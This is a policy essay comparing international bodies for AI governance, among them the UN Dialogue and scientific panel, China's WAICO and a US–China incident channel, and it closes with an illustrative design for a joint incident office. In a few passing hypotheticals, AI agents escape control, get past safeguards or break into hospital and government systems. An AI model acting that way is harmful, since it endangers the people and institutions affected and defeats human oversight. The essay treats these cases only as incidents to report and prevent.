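The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all 193 UN members, along with companies, researchers and campaign groups. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The UN's *FAQ* on the Dialogue lists four bodies as its joint secretariat: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets technical standards; UNESCO, which works on education, science and culture; the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies; and the Secretary-General's office.

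The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair the next one in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office to speak in Geneva. Tanner and colleagues describe this as taking part at the working level.

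Preparing the session involved 1,532 written submissions from organisations and individuals. At 20 minutes each, one person would need about 510 hours, or nearly 13 working weeks, to read them. Somebody also had to summarise them. Governments put help with skills and resources first, while most other groups put safety first, so a summary that gave every submission equal weight could have a different top priority from one that gave more weight to governments.

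The organisers also had to fit seven themes from the resolution into four groups of sessions. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for campaign groups, shows where each theme went. Open-source AI went into the sessions on closing the gap between rich and poor countries, rather than those on safety. That suits a government that wants free software for its hospitals, but one worried that criminals could download a powerful system and remove its safeguards might have preferred the safety sessions. The UN developed the programme through consultations and insists that the grouping does not reopen what governments agreed, but the grouping still affects who is in the room when open-source AI is discussed.

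The Dialogue is not a negotiation, and its co-chairs write the summary of each session themselves. The UN says it chose this format so that every country could take part without the constraints of a formal negotiation. Global Partners Digital points out that the format also reduces the summary's political weight. Both are probably right. Small delegations can speak freely because they will never have to defend the text, but large delegations can also speak freely without intending to change their policies.

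In 2026, the co-chairs found emerging agreement in four areas: AI's promise, the divide between countries, human rights and children, and the need for international cooperation. None of these gives developers guidance on how to test a frontier system or whom to warn if one escapes control.

Paragraph 11 of Resolution 79/325 requires the UN to publish all voluntary contributions, financial or in kind, that help people take part, such as payments for delegates from developing countries. The UN lists four contributors for the first session: the ASEAN Foundation, the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, the Heinrich Böll Foundation and Slovakia's foreign ministry. The joint secretariat selects the people who get the support, which makes it harder for a donor to fill the meeting with its allies.

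The list doesn't show how much each funder gave. Readers also need some background knowledge to interpret it, because the Ebert and Böll foundations are each close to a German political party and get most of their money from the German state. The sums are probably modest. If an AI company joined the list, governments would have a stronger reason to ask how much it had paid and what it had asked for in return.

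The ITU is also connected to companies through the AI for Good Global Commission, which its head helped launch in July 2026. The commission's roughly 44 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Its declared priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, which has little to do with frontier AI. But the ITU will also help run a Dialogue at which governments may discuss rules for the same companies.

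It is uncertain how long the Dialogue will last. The UN calls it a recurring annual mechanism, but participants at a July expert meeting, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, noted that its current mandate covers only one more session. The General Assembly can extend the mandate, and a review of the UN's wider agreement on digital cooperation is due at the Assembly's next session. Until the Assembly extends the mandate, the secretariat cannot safely promise to follow up in 2028 on what governments offer to do in 2027.

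### Is the UN's scientific panel independent?

The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members assess research on AI outside the military field. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, co-chair it. The panel presented its preliminary report at the Geneva session. It estimated that the United States holds about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the panel's work.

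On 8 July 2026, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues published a critique in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, *The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence*. The title disputes the proof of independence without accusing the panel of bias. A panel free of outside control can still fail to show that it is, and a government that distrusts the UN is unlikely to give the panel the benefit of the doubt.

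According to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel, members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. No more than two members may share a nationality. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the panel's secretariat, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. The secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

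The ban on UN approval is the strongest of these protections, because it removes the most obvious way for officials to soften a finding. It also gives the panel more freedom than the climate panel, whose summary governments approve line by line. But because no government has endorsed the result, a minister who dislikes a finding can ignore it more easily than if their own delegation had approved it.

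The disclosure rule is weaker. A panel member who also advises an AI company can declare this and then help write the chapter on the risks of that company's products. To reassure outsiders, the UN would also need to publish the declarations and explain when a member has to leave a discussion. Its FAQ mentions the duty to disclose but no rule about stepping aside.

The way members are chosen could also raise questions. More than 2,600 people applied, and the Secretary-General recommended 40 of them to the General Assembly, which appointed them. His office had a great deal of discretion, because many different lists could have met the criteria, which included expertise and a balance of regions and sexes. The panel's independence therefore rests partly on trust in the Secretary-General, though this discretion does not suggest that he chose badly.

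It is unclear who wrote the report. The secretariat provides logistical help and "other substantive support as requested by the Panel". The members first met on 3 March and published on 1 July, so they had less than four months to cover subjects from computing to child safety. Staff could easily have done much of the research and drafting. This would be normal, as the climate panel's support units show, but the AI panel could answer suspicion by listing who drafted each part.

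Bengio's other roles also complicate matters. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, and co-wrote the July memo calling for a more durable summit secretariat. Participants at the July expert meeting saw different forums converging on the same AI risks, partly because of the safety report and the panel's report. Agreement between the two reports is less impressive because Bengio helped to lead both. However, each report had many other contributors, and Ressa comes from a very different field, so it would be unfair to treat the reports as Bengio's opinion alone.

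### The new organisation in Shanghai

China has proposed a more permanent institution. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The full list in RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Serbia. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Sputnik's *多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By 12 August, 38 countries had signed, none of them members of the G7 or the European Union.

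Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies, analysed the agreement in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column for the newspaper *Kommersant*. She explains that WAICO will have a council and a secretariat. Each member has one vote in the council, which will try to reach consensus and, if it cannot, decide by a two-thirds majority. The organisation may deal only with civilian uses of AI. It will help members coordinate standards, train specialists and run joint projects. Members are to settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration.

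Equal votes do not give members equal influence over what the council votes on. As Sytnik points out, the staff will prepare the decisions, and the agreement requires regional balance in the secretariat but not a fixed rotation. The agreement also doesn't provide a permanent, independent panel of technical experts, although WAICO intends to help coordinate technical standards. A member with few engineers would have to rely on advice from the secretariat or another member, and China would be an obvious choice.

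Members will pay annual contributions. WAICO may also earn income from joint projects and, if the council agrees, accept donations from governments, companies, individuals and others. Sytnik writes that the agreement sets no limit on one donor's share, requires no public register of income and has no separate procedure for conflicts of interest. These are the most important protections when a company funds an office that may help write the rules for that company.

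Requiring the council's approval provides some protection. If all 38 signatories joined and voted, a donation would need 26 votes, so 13 members could block it. But if a large AI company offered to pay for training centres in 20 member countries, those governments would have good reason to vote yes, and the others would have to argue against a popular gift. A limit on donations agreed in advance would avoid that argument.

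Sytnik's criticism is more telling because she comes from a founding country and wants Russia to work with the organisation. But her column is a short opinion piece about an organisation that has barely begun. Founding treaties often leave detailed financial rules to the governing body, so the council could still adopt a cap and a register, most easily before the first large donor arrives.

WAICO's legal status was still unsettled in November. According to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said on 9 November that China was the first country to ratify its founding agreement and that work to set up the organisation was continuing. Russia accepted the agreement soon afterwards. According to Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*, the Russian foreign ministry had to notify the Chinese government,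 which keeps the official record of who has joined.

Klerk's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date when both the Russian decree and the agreement itself took effect. The date for the agreement is probably a mistake, because a Russian decree cannot bring a treaty into force for 37 other countries, and most treaties of this kind need a minimum number of ratifications first.

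The choice of secretary-general will give outsiders an early sign of how independent the office is likely to be. China proposed the organisation, hosts its headquarters and holds its treaty records, so even a fair Chinese secretary-general might have trouble convincing others of their impartiality. A respected official from Brazil or Indonesia would find that easier, particularly if the members also limited how many staff could come from any one country.

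Much of WAICO's appeal comes from practical help rather than from running negotiations. China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places and has offered a weather-warning system to 30 of these countries. Sytnik notes that the UN can bring every country together to discuss principles but does not provide chips, computing power or rights to use AI models. Governments that need those things may care less about who does the secretariat work.

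Joining WAICO already means taking sides. The United States leads a rival group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and rare minerals. Kazakhstan has joined both. Sytnik reports that Washington drafted a warning that countries joining the competing Chinese system could lose their place in the American group, though this was not a formal rule. The United Arab Emirates, host of the 2028 summit, has joined Pax Silica but not WAICO. India, Egypt and Saudi Arabia have also stayed out of WAICO. An office will struggle to look neutral, whatever its staff do, if a government can lose its place in another group by joining.

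The UN has tried to keep good relations with WAICO. Its Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese proposal, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His attendance may help the UN and WAICO avoid duplicating work. But his office is part of the joint secretariat of the Global Dialogue, and American officials who see WAICO as a rival may trust that secretariat less because of his remarks.

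### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The US–China dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 come closest to what a frontier AI agreement would cover, because they concern dangerous events and involve the two leading powers. They also rely least on outside help, since the two governments talk directly and each supplies and pays its own officials.

The two governments gave the dialogue different names, an early sign that it had no joint office. The difference may have been deliberate, because it let each government use words that suited its own public, and a secretariat that insisted on one title might have delayed the agreement. But inconsistent wording would be dangerous in an incident report. If an American official writes that an AI agent "escaped", a Chinese duty officer needs to know whether it reached the internet, copied itself to another computer or merely left its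 assigned folder.

Rival powers can solve this without a third party. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and, in 1987, agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital to exchange notifications about missile launches and similar events. Each government staffed its own end. An AI channel could work the same way, with a standard form that both sides have practised using.

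Missiles belonged to governments, but companies build most frontier AI systems. After the Hugging Face break-in, engineers at that company and at OpenAI were better placed than any diplomat to find out what had happened. A government can pass on only what its companies have told it, and companies may hesitate to share information that will go to a competitor's government. So Paul Triolo seems right to suggest that the channel would need its own technical staff. The staff would have to understand the engineers' account and remove details that could help somebody copy the attack.

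The channel also has no shared register of messages. Each government will keep its own log, so the two could disagree about how quickly one of them replied, as they could over the 72-hour deadline in the earlier example.

### Private meetings between scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought scientists together without their governments since October 2023. The first meeting was in England, and later ones were in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants include prominent Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, prepares the meetings with partner institutions, and private donations pay for much of the work.

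The organisers do much of what a secretariat would do, such as choosing whom to invite, preparing papers and helping the participants agree a joint statement. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed several "red lines" for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. Because they signed as individuals, they could go further than diplomats acting under instructions, but no government or company has to follow the statement, and the organisers have no signatory government or company to follow up with.

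Private money helps these meetings continue when governments are not talking to each other. But if a donor also campaigned for limits on AI, a company could fairly ask whether this had affected who was invited. Publishing the donors' names and how participants are chosen would give critics specific facts to check, though it would not satisfy everyone.

### How the arrangements compare

The OECD and WAICO are the two organisations best suited to become a permanent secretariat, but neither includes both main rivals, since China is not in the OECD and the United States is not in WAICO. The UN has permanent staff and includes both countries, but countries do not negotiate in its Dialogue. Both countries also take part in the summits, which have produced pledges from companies, but most of the summit staff change with the host.

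| Arrangement | Host | Who pays | Staff | Main tasks | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Switzerland in 2027, United Arab Emirates in 2028 | Mainly the host | Mostly the host's officials | Run the meeting and prepare declarations | Make the next host follow up old pledges |
| International AI Safety Report | Britain | British government | Staff at the AI Security Institute | Organise drafting and expert comments | Demand company data |
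| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Britain coordinates | Each member for its own experts | National testing bodies | Compare methods and run joint tests | Require access to a company's system |
| OECD support for the Hiroshima process | OECD, Paris | OECD members, with some voluntary money | OECD employees | Collect and publish companies' answers | Inspect or punish companies |
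| UN Global Dialogue | Geneva in 2026, New York in 2027 | UN bodies, with voluntary support for participants | Joint secretariat of four UN bodies | Handle submissions and run sessions | Negotiate or enforce rules |
| UN scientific panel | UN | UN bodies provide the support | UN digital office, ITU and UNESCO | Support an annual assessment | Set rules or prescribe policy |
| WAICO | China, in Shanghai | Members, with donations and project income allowed | Secretariat still taking shape in November 2026 | Coordinate standards, training and joint projects | Impose arbitration or deal with military AI |
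| US–China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | Each government for its own side | Each government's officials | Discuss risks and pass on warnings | Provide a shared, neutral record |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Varies | Largely private donors | Safe AI Forum and partners | Bring scientists together and prepare statements | Commit any government or company |
| Partnership on AI's pledge tracking | Partnership on AI | The Partnership's own funders | The Partnership's employees | Record progress on summit pledges | Decide what a disputed pledge means |

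## Could a neutral secretariat work for frontier AI agreements?

No neutral secretariat for frontier AI exists yet, so the evidence consists of proposals, older offices and what the United States and China have done so far. The proposals range from a few people who would keep the files between AI summits to a body that would help stop companies from training more capable systems. A government could accept the file-keepers with little scrutiny, but it would want to know much more about anyone with a say over what its companies may build.

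### A small permanent team for the summits

Velasco and colleagues compare three ways to staff the AI summits. With light coordination, the host government does nearly all the work, perhaps with help from the previous and next hosts. With a formal secretariat, a permanent and independent office does the work. They recommend a hybrid, in which a small core team stays on from summit to summit and works with a team that each host appoints.

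They object to light coordination because knowledge is lost when the host changes. Their worries about a formal secretariat are more political. The early summits produced results partly because the host countries' leaders cared about them, and leaders care more about an event they can shape. A prime minister who had to follow a permanent office's programme might send a junior minister to open the summit. Governments would also have to negotiate the office's funding and legal status before it could do anything useful. A hybrid can start with a few people and grow if members find them helpful.

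Under this plan, four permanent staff might work in Geneva in 2027 and then take the register of company pledges to the United Arab Emirates in 2028. A committee of the leading AI countries would set the agenda on frontier AI, and the Emirates would choose the other themes.

The recommendation is sensible, but it rests on judgement rather than evidence that hybrids work better. The memo describes itself as a practical guide, not academic research, and it drew on a workshop with people who had organised earlier summits. Its example of a hybrid is the OECD's work for the G20, which it acknowledges is controversial. The 30 authors included researchers from Beijing and Shanghai as well as Britain and America, which is somewhat encouraging, though the memo says they did not necessarily agree with every recommendation.

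In their July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues reported that the summits had hosts through 2028. The memo had asked for two years' notice, though it also called for the leading AI countries to vote between competing bids. The core team still does not exist, and the update again recommends a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings alongside the summits. Governments had followed the easiest advice, since naming a host early takes only an announcement. A core team needs someone to pay its salaries in the months after a summit, when leaders get little publicity from the process.

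### Staff for a treaty

A treaty that limited AI would need more than record-keepers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, has published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training an AI system with more than 10^24 calculations. Developers using between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and have to accept monitoring, while smaller projects could proceed freely.

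An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks on them, such as finding stocks of AI chips and monitoring how they are used. The draft also supports separate American and Chinese verification efforts, so neither power would have to trust the technical staff completely. This is realistic, and it makes the staff's neutrality less important, since a government that doubted one of their reports could compare it with its own information. But the staff might have to work between two sets of intelligence, neither of which they could see in full.

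Other proposals take the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model, because its own inspectors visit sites in countries that distrust one another. In 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he favoured the idea of a similar agency for AI. But AI systems would be harder to inspect than uranium, which inspectors can weigh and seal in a container, because a thief can copy a finished system onto a few drives. Scher and colleagues therefore concentrate on chips, which are expensive and specialised, and which a frontier developer needs in thousands. This should help to catch new training, but it does much less about systems that are already trained.

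The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, promotes a conditional AI safety treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of any system trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The network could pause a system's development if the risks were unacceptable. This would avoid creating a large new agency, and the institutes already employ people who know how to test AI. However, the existing network does not include China, and American and Chinese companies would be unlikely to accept a pause that the other country's institute had voted for.

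All of these treaty bodies would carry out inspections as well as serve as secretariats, so most of the obstacles below are greater for them than for a small summit team.

### Who would host it?

No existing organisation suits everyone, since WAICO has no members from the G7 or the European Union and the OECD lacks China. Velasco and colleagues list 16 possible members for talks on advanced AI. Eleven of them belong to the OECD, and the European Union takes part in its work, but China, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are outside. The UN includes every country, but President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

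The founders do not have to choose from this list. They could create their own office, as China, Japan and South Korea did in Seoul. An informal series of summits has no legal existence, so it cannot rent a room or sign an employment contract, but it could place its staff in an institution that can. The Mine Ban Convention's support unit, for example, works from a demining centre in Geneva. A summit team could work from a university on similar terms, if the agreement stated that the university had no say in its work.

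Someone would still have to choose a host country. Britain and Argentina argued for twelve years over the Antarctic secretariat's location, but that location was to be permanent. A team of four could move every few years, which would be inconvenient for their families but would give no host much time to exploit its position.

### Can the staff do their job without seeing secrets?

Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of the agreement they propose. An inspector checking a data centre for forbidden training may also learn how its owner connects the chips, information a competitor would pay for.

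Much of what another government needs in an emergency is less sensitive. For example, the United States could tell China that an AI agent from an American company has been inside the booking systems of three hospitals in Chengdu since Tuesday. Chinese officials would then know where to look, without learning how the agent got past its safeguards. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, propose limiting messages to facts of this kind about an incident. Neither government would use the channel to exchange intelligence or argue about blame.

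This works for warnings but does not help much with limits. To confirm that nobody has trained a system with more than 10^24 calculations, an inspectorate has to find the chips and learn something about how their owners are using them. That means overcoming secrecy, which a secretariat that keeps a register does not have to do.

### Would it be too slow?

American and Chinese leaders first discussed the dangers of AI at a high level in 2023, near San Francisco, but did not agree on a channel for incidents until September 2026. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

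Technical limits can go out of date much faster than that, because developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same computing power. Suppose that better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer who stayed at the legal limit of 10^24 calculations could match a system that needs this many today:

2^3 × 10^24 = 8 × 10^24

Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese system DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train. So within three years the limit would permit systems more capable than DeepSeek-R1, which it would have banned at the start.

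Governments can make a treaty's numerical limits easier to change than the rest of its text. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties can tighten the timetable for a chemical the treaty already covers by a decision at their annual meeting, without each country ratifying the change, and they have done so several times. Scher and colleagues would also let the parties change the limits after the agreement takes effect, and they want few governments on the council, partly so that it can act quickly.

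The speed of AI is partly an argument for permanent staff, because somebody has to prepare quick changes and an annual summit without staff would be slower still. The drawback is that the staff would gain influence, because governments tend to argue about the number they are given. If the technical body proposed 3 × 10^23, a government that wanted no change would have to explain why the experts were wrong.

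### Companies in three roles at once

An AI company could be a party to an agreement, the best source of expertise on it and a donor to the office that serves it. Each role may be harmless by itself. But suppose an engineer on loan from one company has to judge whether an accident at a rival was serious, and her employer also funds the accident database. The rival would have good reason to dispute her judgment even if it was fair.

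Velasco and colleagues want the leading companies to take part in the talks on advanced AI, perhaps as observers, because only a handful of companies build these systems. Their help is hard to avoid, and even the memo had two authors who worked at Google DeepMind, which had signed the Seoul commitments. Those two may have improved the advice a good deal, but an office that records pledges could not let a signatory help write its reports.

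One solution is to let companies speak at meetings and answer written questions, but bar them from funding the office's core work and bar their employees from handling files on their own company or a competitor. The office could instead borrow experts from government testing bodies, within the limits on secondment that UNSCOM's experience suggests.

Domestic law offers a neater solution for an agreement between the United States and China. Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Each company would then have to report to its own government, and the office would deal only with the two governments. Elmgren and Koh consider domestic reporting underdeveloped in both countries, but argue that the governments should start on the channel anyway because waiting for mature systems could take too long.

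The weakness of this solution is that a government might hold back a report that embarrassed one of its most important companies. The office would have no way of knowing, so journalists and independent researchers would be the only real check.

### If Washington and Beijing prefer to deal directly

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and expected to meet again in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Leaders who can settle a question in an hour have little reason to wait for a secretariat's paper. Moravcsik's doubts about international officials also seem to apply here, since both governments have plenty of their own diplomats and engineers.

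But direct talks can produce agreements with unclear terms. After the leaders met in Shenzhen in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI. VOA reports that no written statement included the agreement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions from the same interview, one covering "any military decisions" that AI makes and the other only a "major military operation". An automatic gun that shot down a single drone could violate the first version but comply with the second. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for AI always to remain under human control, with no mention of the military.

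On the day of Bessent's interview, Trump also announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody gave details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. A note-taker working for both leaders could have asked them for these details before they left the room.

The leaders may have preferred to leave it vague. If so, they would not want a neutral note-taker, however well the role was designed.

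Neutral staff might have been more useful at the official 2024 talks in Switzerland. Four people who attended described the talks in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Americans wanted to discuss the danger of runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation treated it as almost theoretical and turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal for limits as "a trap". Staff who had prepared the agenda with both sides might have discovered these different priorities beforehand, and the Americans could then have sent a smaller delegation and expected less. The staff could not have removed the Chinese grievance over export controls. The United States tightened its chip restrictions again on 16 November 2026, three days before the leaders met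 in Shenzhen.

This objection is largely right about decisions and urgent warnings, which the two governments will want to handle themselves. It is weaker for records, because even governments that negotiate directly can benefit from one agreed account of what they said, provided they want to be held to it.

### Does an office have to wait for political will?

Perhaps the design of a secretariat matters much less than whether governments want an agreement. Velasco and colleagues consider sustained political will a bigger challenge than the choice between a flexible and a rigid structure. Scher and colleagues concede that the will to adopt their agreement does not yet exist. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

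The events of 2026 support this view. In May, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI policy centre in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. By the end of September, the two governments had agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, without any secretariat persuading them. The newspaper attributes the change to alarm in both capitals about Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with powerful hacking abilities. If alarm about one model can achieve more in a few months than years of meetings, a donor who wants an agreement might do better to pay for demonstrations of what AI can do.

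Offices sometimes start work before the treaties they serve take effect. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, eleven years before governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which created much of the work its inspectors do today. Governments agreed on the text of a treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, but it is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. A provisional secretariat in Vienna has nonetheless built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected North Korea's nuclear tests.

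These examples don't show that an office can create political will. Governments already wanted some nuclear inspections in 1957, and the Vienna staff began with a finished treaty text. Other offices may also have prepared for a treaty and closed when none came, and few people would remember them.

A more modest version of the reply is stronger. Political will can arrive suddenly and fade, so it helps to have somebody ready. Trump and Xi established a Board of Trade after their May 2026 summit, and its officials first met on 13 November, about six months later. If alarm about a new AI model lasted six months, an office that governments began designing on the first day might hold its first meeting just as they were losing interest. Scher and colleagues make a similar argument for drafting their treaty now.

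A small office could also become an excuse for doing nothing more. Leaders could cite it when asked what they had done about AI. This drawback is probably small, since leaders can already announce "joint guardrails" without an office.

### An illustrative office for the US–China channel

The office described here is an illustration that neither government has proposed. It would add a small joint staff to the channel Elmgren and Koh designed.

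In their version, each government runs its own end of the channel. The State Department could lead the American end, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. Both ends would be civilian, because China tends to cut military contacts when relations are bad. Urgent warnings would go directly from one end to the other.

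The two sides would send warnings directly to each other over this line, not through the joint office, so a warning would still get through if none of the office's staff were available. The office would keep a standard form and a glossary in English and Chinese, test the line, record when messages arrive, and prepare regular meetings of the two sides.

The form needs a definition of an incident, and suggestions differ. Elmgren and Koh define it as an event in which an AI system endangers life or property and which requires an urgent, large-scale response. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent that gets into websites or other internet resources without permission. An agent that broke into a government data portal but did no damage would fit Triolo's description but probably not Elmgren and Koh's definition. The form could therefore have one box for urgent warnings and another for information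 that can wait until morning. Routine messages would also give the duty officers practice.

The form should help the receiver to believe the sender. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, points out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A message calling it an accident would give the receiver little reason to believe it, because an attacker would send the same message. If the form also had to list the accounts and internet addresses that the agents are using, the receiver could block them, which a real attacker would not want. An attacker could list only half of them, so the list would be useful evidence of good faith but not proof.

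The office would have a staff of eight. The director would come from a third country and serve a single six-year term, so that she would not need either government's support for reappointment. Each government would second one deputy, and the office itself would hire two engineers, two translators and an administrator. Eight people are too few to watch the line at all hours, since staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave. The two governments would have to staff their own duty desks day and night, while software kept the joint office's log.

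Geneva would be a reasonable host. The 2024 talks took place in Switzerland, and nothing suggests that the location caused their failure. After the Crypto AG affair, both governments should assume that somebody will try to eavesdrop, so each would keep its own copy of the register and inspect the equipment.

**Funding.** If each post costs $200,000 a year and other expenses come to $400,000, the office needs $2 million. Each government would owe half of this as an assessed contribution, and the office would take no money from companies or foundations. With only two members, a cap on each one's share would be useless, because either could remove half the budget by refusing to pay. So each would also pay $750,000 into a reserve before the office opened. The total of $1.5 million would keep two people and a small room for three years:

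3 × (2 × $200,000 + $100,000) = $1.5 million

The office's staff would see when a message was sent, when it arrived and whether the sender had marked it urgent, but they could not read it. The sender's software would give the office a fingerprint of the message, a short string of characters that would change if anybody altered a word. If Beijing later said the warning mentioned one hospital and Washington said it mentioned three, both could produce their copies and the office could check which one matched the fingerprint. A short form has a limited number of possible answers, so a spy could try them all until one matched. The software would prevent this by adding a long random number to each message before computing the fingerprint.

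The fingerprint would show what the sender wrote but not whether it was true. That is enough for a record-keeper, which should not have to vouch for either government's claims.

### When one side stops answering

The channel is most likely to fail because one side doesn't answer. Elmgren and Koh recall that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. China also left a separate defence telephone link unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. Even in normal times, a call on that link requires 48 hours' notice.

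The office could not make anyone pick up the phone. It could follow a timetable that both governments had accepted in advance:

| Time without a reply | What happens |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | The sender's software repeats the warning by a second route |
| 2 hours | The deputy from the silent country telephones her own capital |
| 24 hours | The office records "delivered, not acknowledged" and sends both governments the same entry |
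| 30 days | The director offers a meeting about the line itself, with nothing else on the agenda |
| 6 months | The office shrinks to two people, who keep the archive and go on testing the line |

Regular tests make silence easier to interpret. If Beijing's duty desk answers a test on Tuesday and ignores a warning on Thursday, the equipment is probably still working. Washington still would not know whether someone had ordered the desk to stay silent or an officer was waiting for permission to reply, and the office should not guess. A government that wanted to hide its reasons could also stop answering the tests.

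The sender should keep sending warnings even if the other government refuses to reply, because that government may still read them and block the accounts they list. The office would keep an unanswered warning out of the press for the first six months. Publicity might shame the government into answering, but it could equally give it a reason to leave the channel.

The different parts of the illustration have very different support:

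| Part | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| A direct line, with government staff at each end | Precedent: the American and Soviet Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers |
| A diplomat in charge, with a technical deputy | Partly precedent: the American centre pairs a State Department director with a military deputy |
| Regular meetings on a narrow subject | Precedent: US–China talks on safety at sea, though these have also broken down |
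| Equal shares of the budget | Precedent: the Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat |
| A director from a country outside the dispute | Precedent: the Antarctic Treaty's first executive secretary |
| Fingerprints instead of messages | Ordinary computing practice, but no case from diplomacy |
| A reserve that outlasts a quarrel | A guess, prompted by KEDO's long suspension |
| The deadlines, staff numbers and costs | Invented |

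*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, uses the two countries' talks on safety at sea as a model for a standing dialogue on AI. Godek and Elmgren argue that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides see some value in them. However, China cancelled the maritime meetings after Pelosi's visit, and they resumed only in 2024. The example is better evidence that talks can restart than that they will continue through a crisis.

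The case for the joint office is the weakest, because the American and Soviet centres exchanged notifications without any neutral staff between them. Washington and Beijing could reasonably open the two duty desks first, let a working group write the form and the glossary, and add a joint office only if they began arguing about the content of messages.
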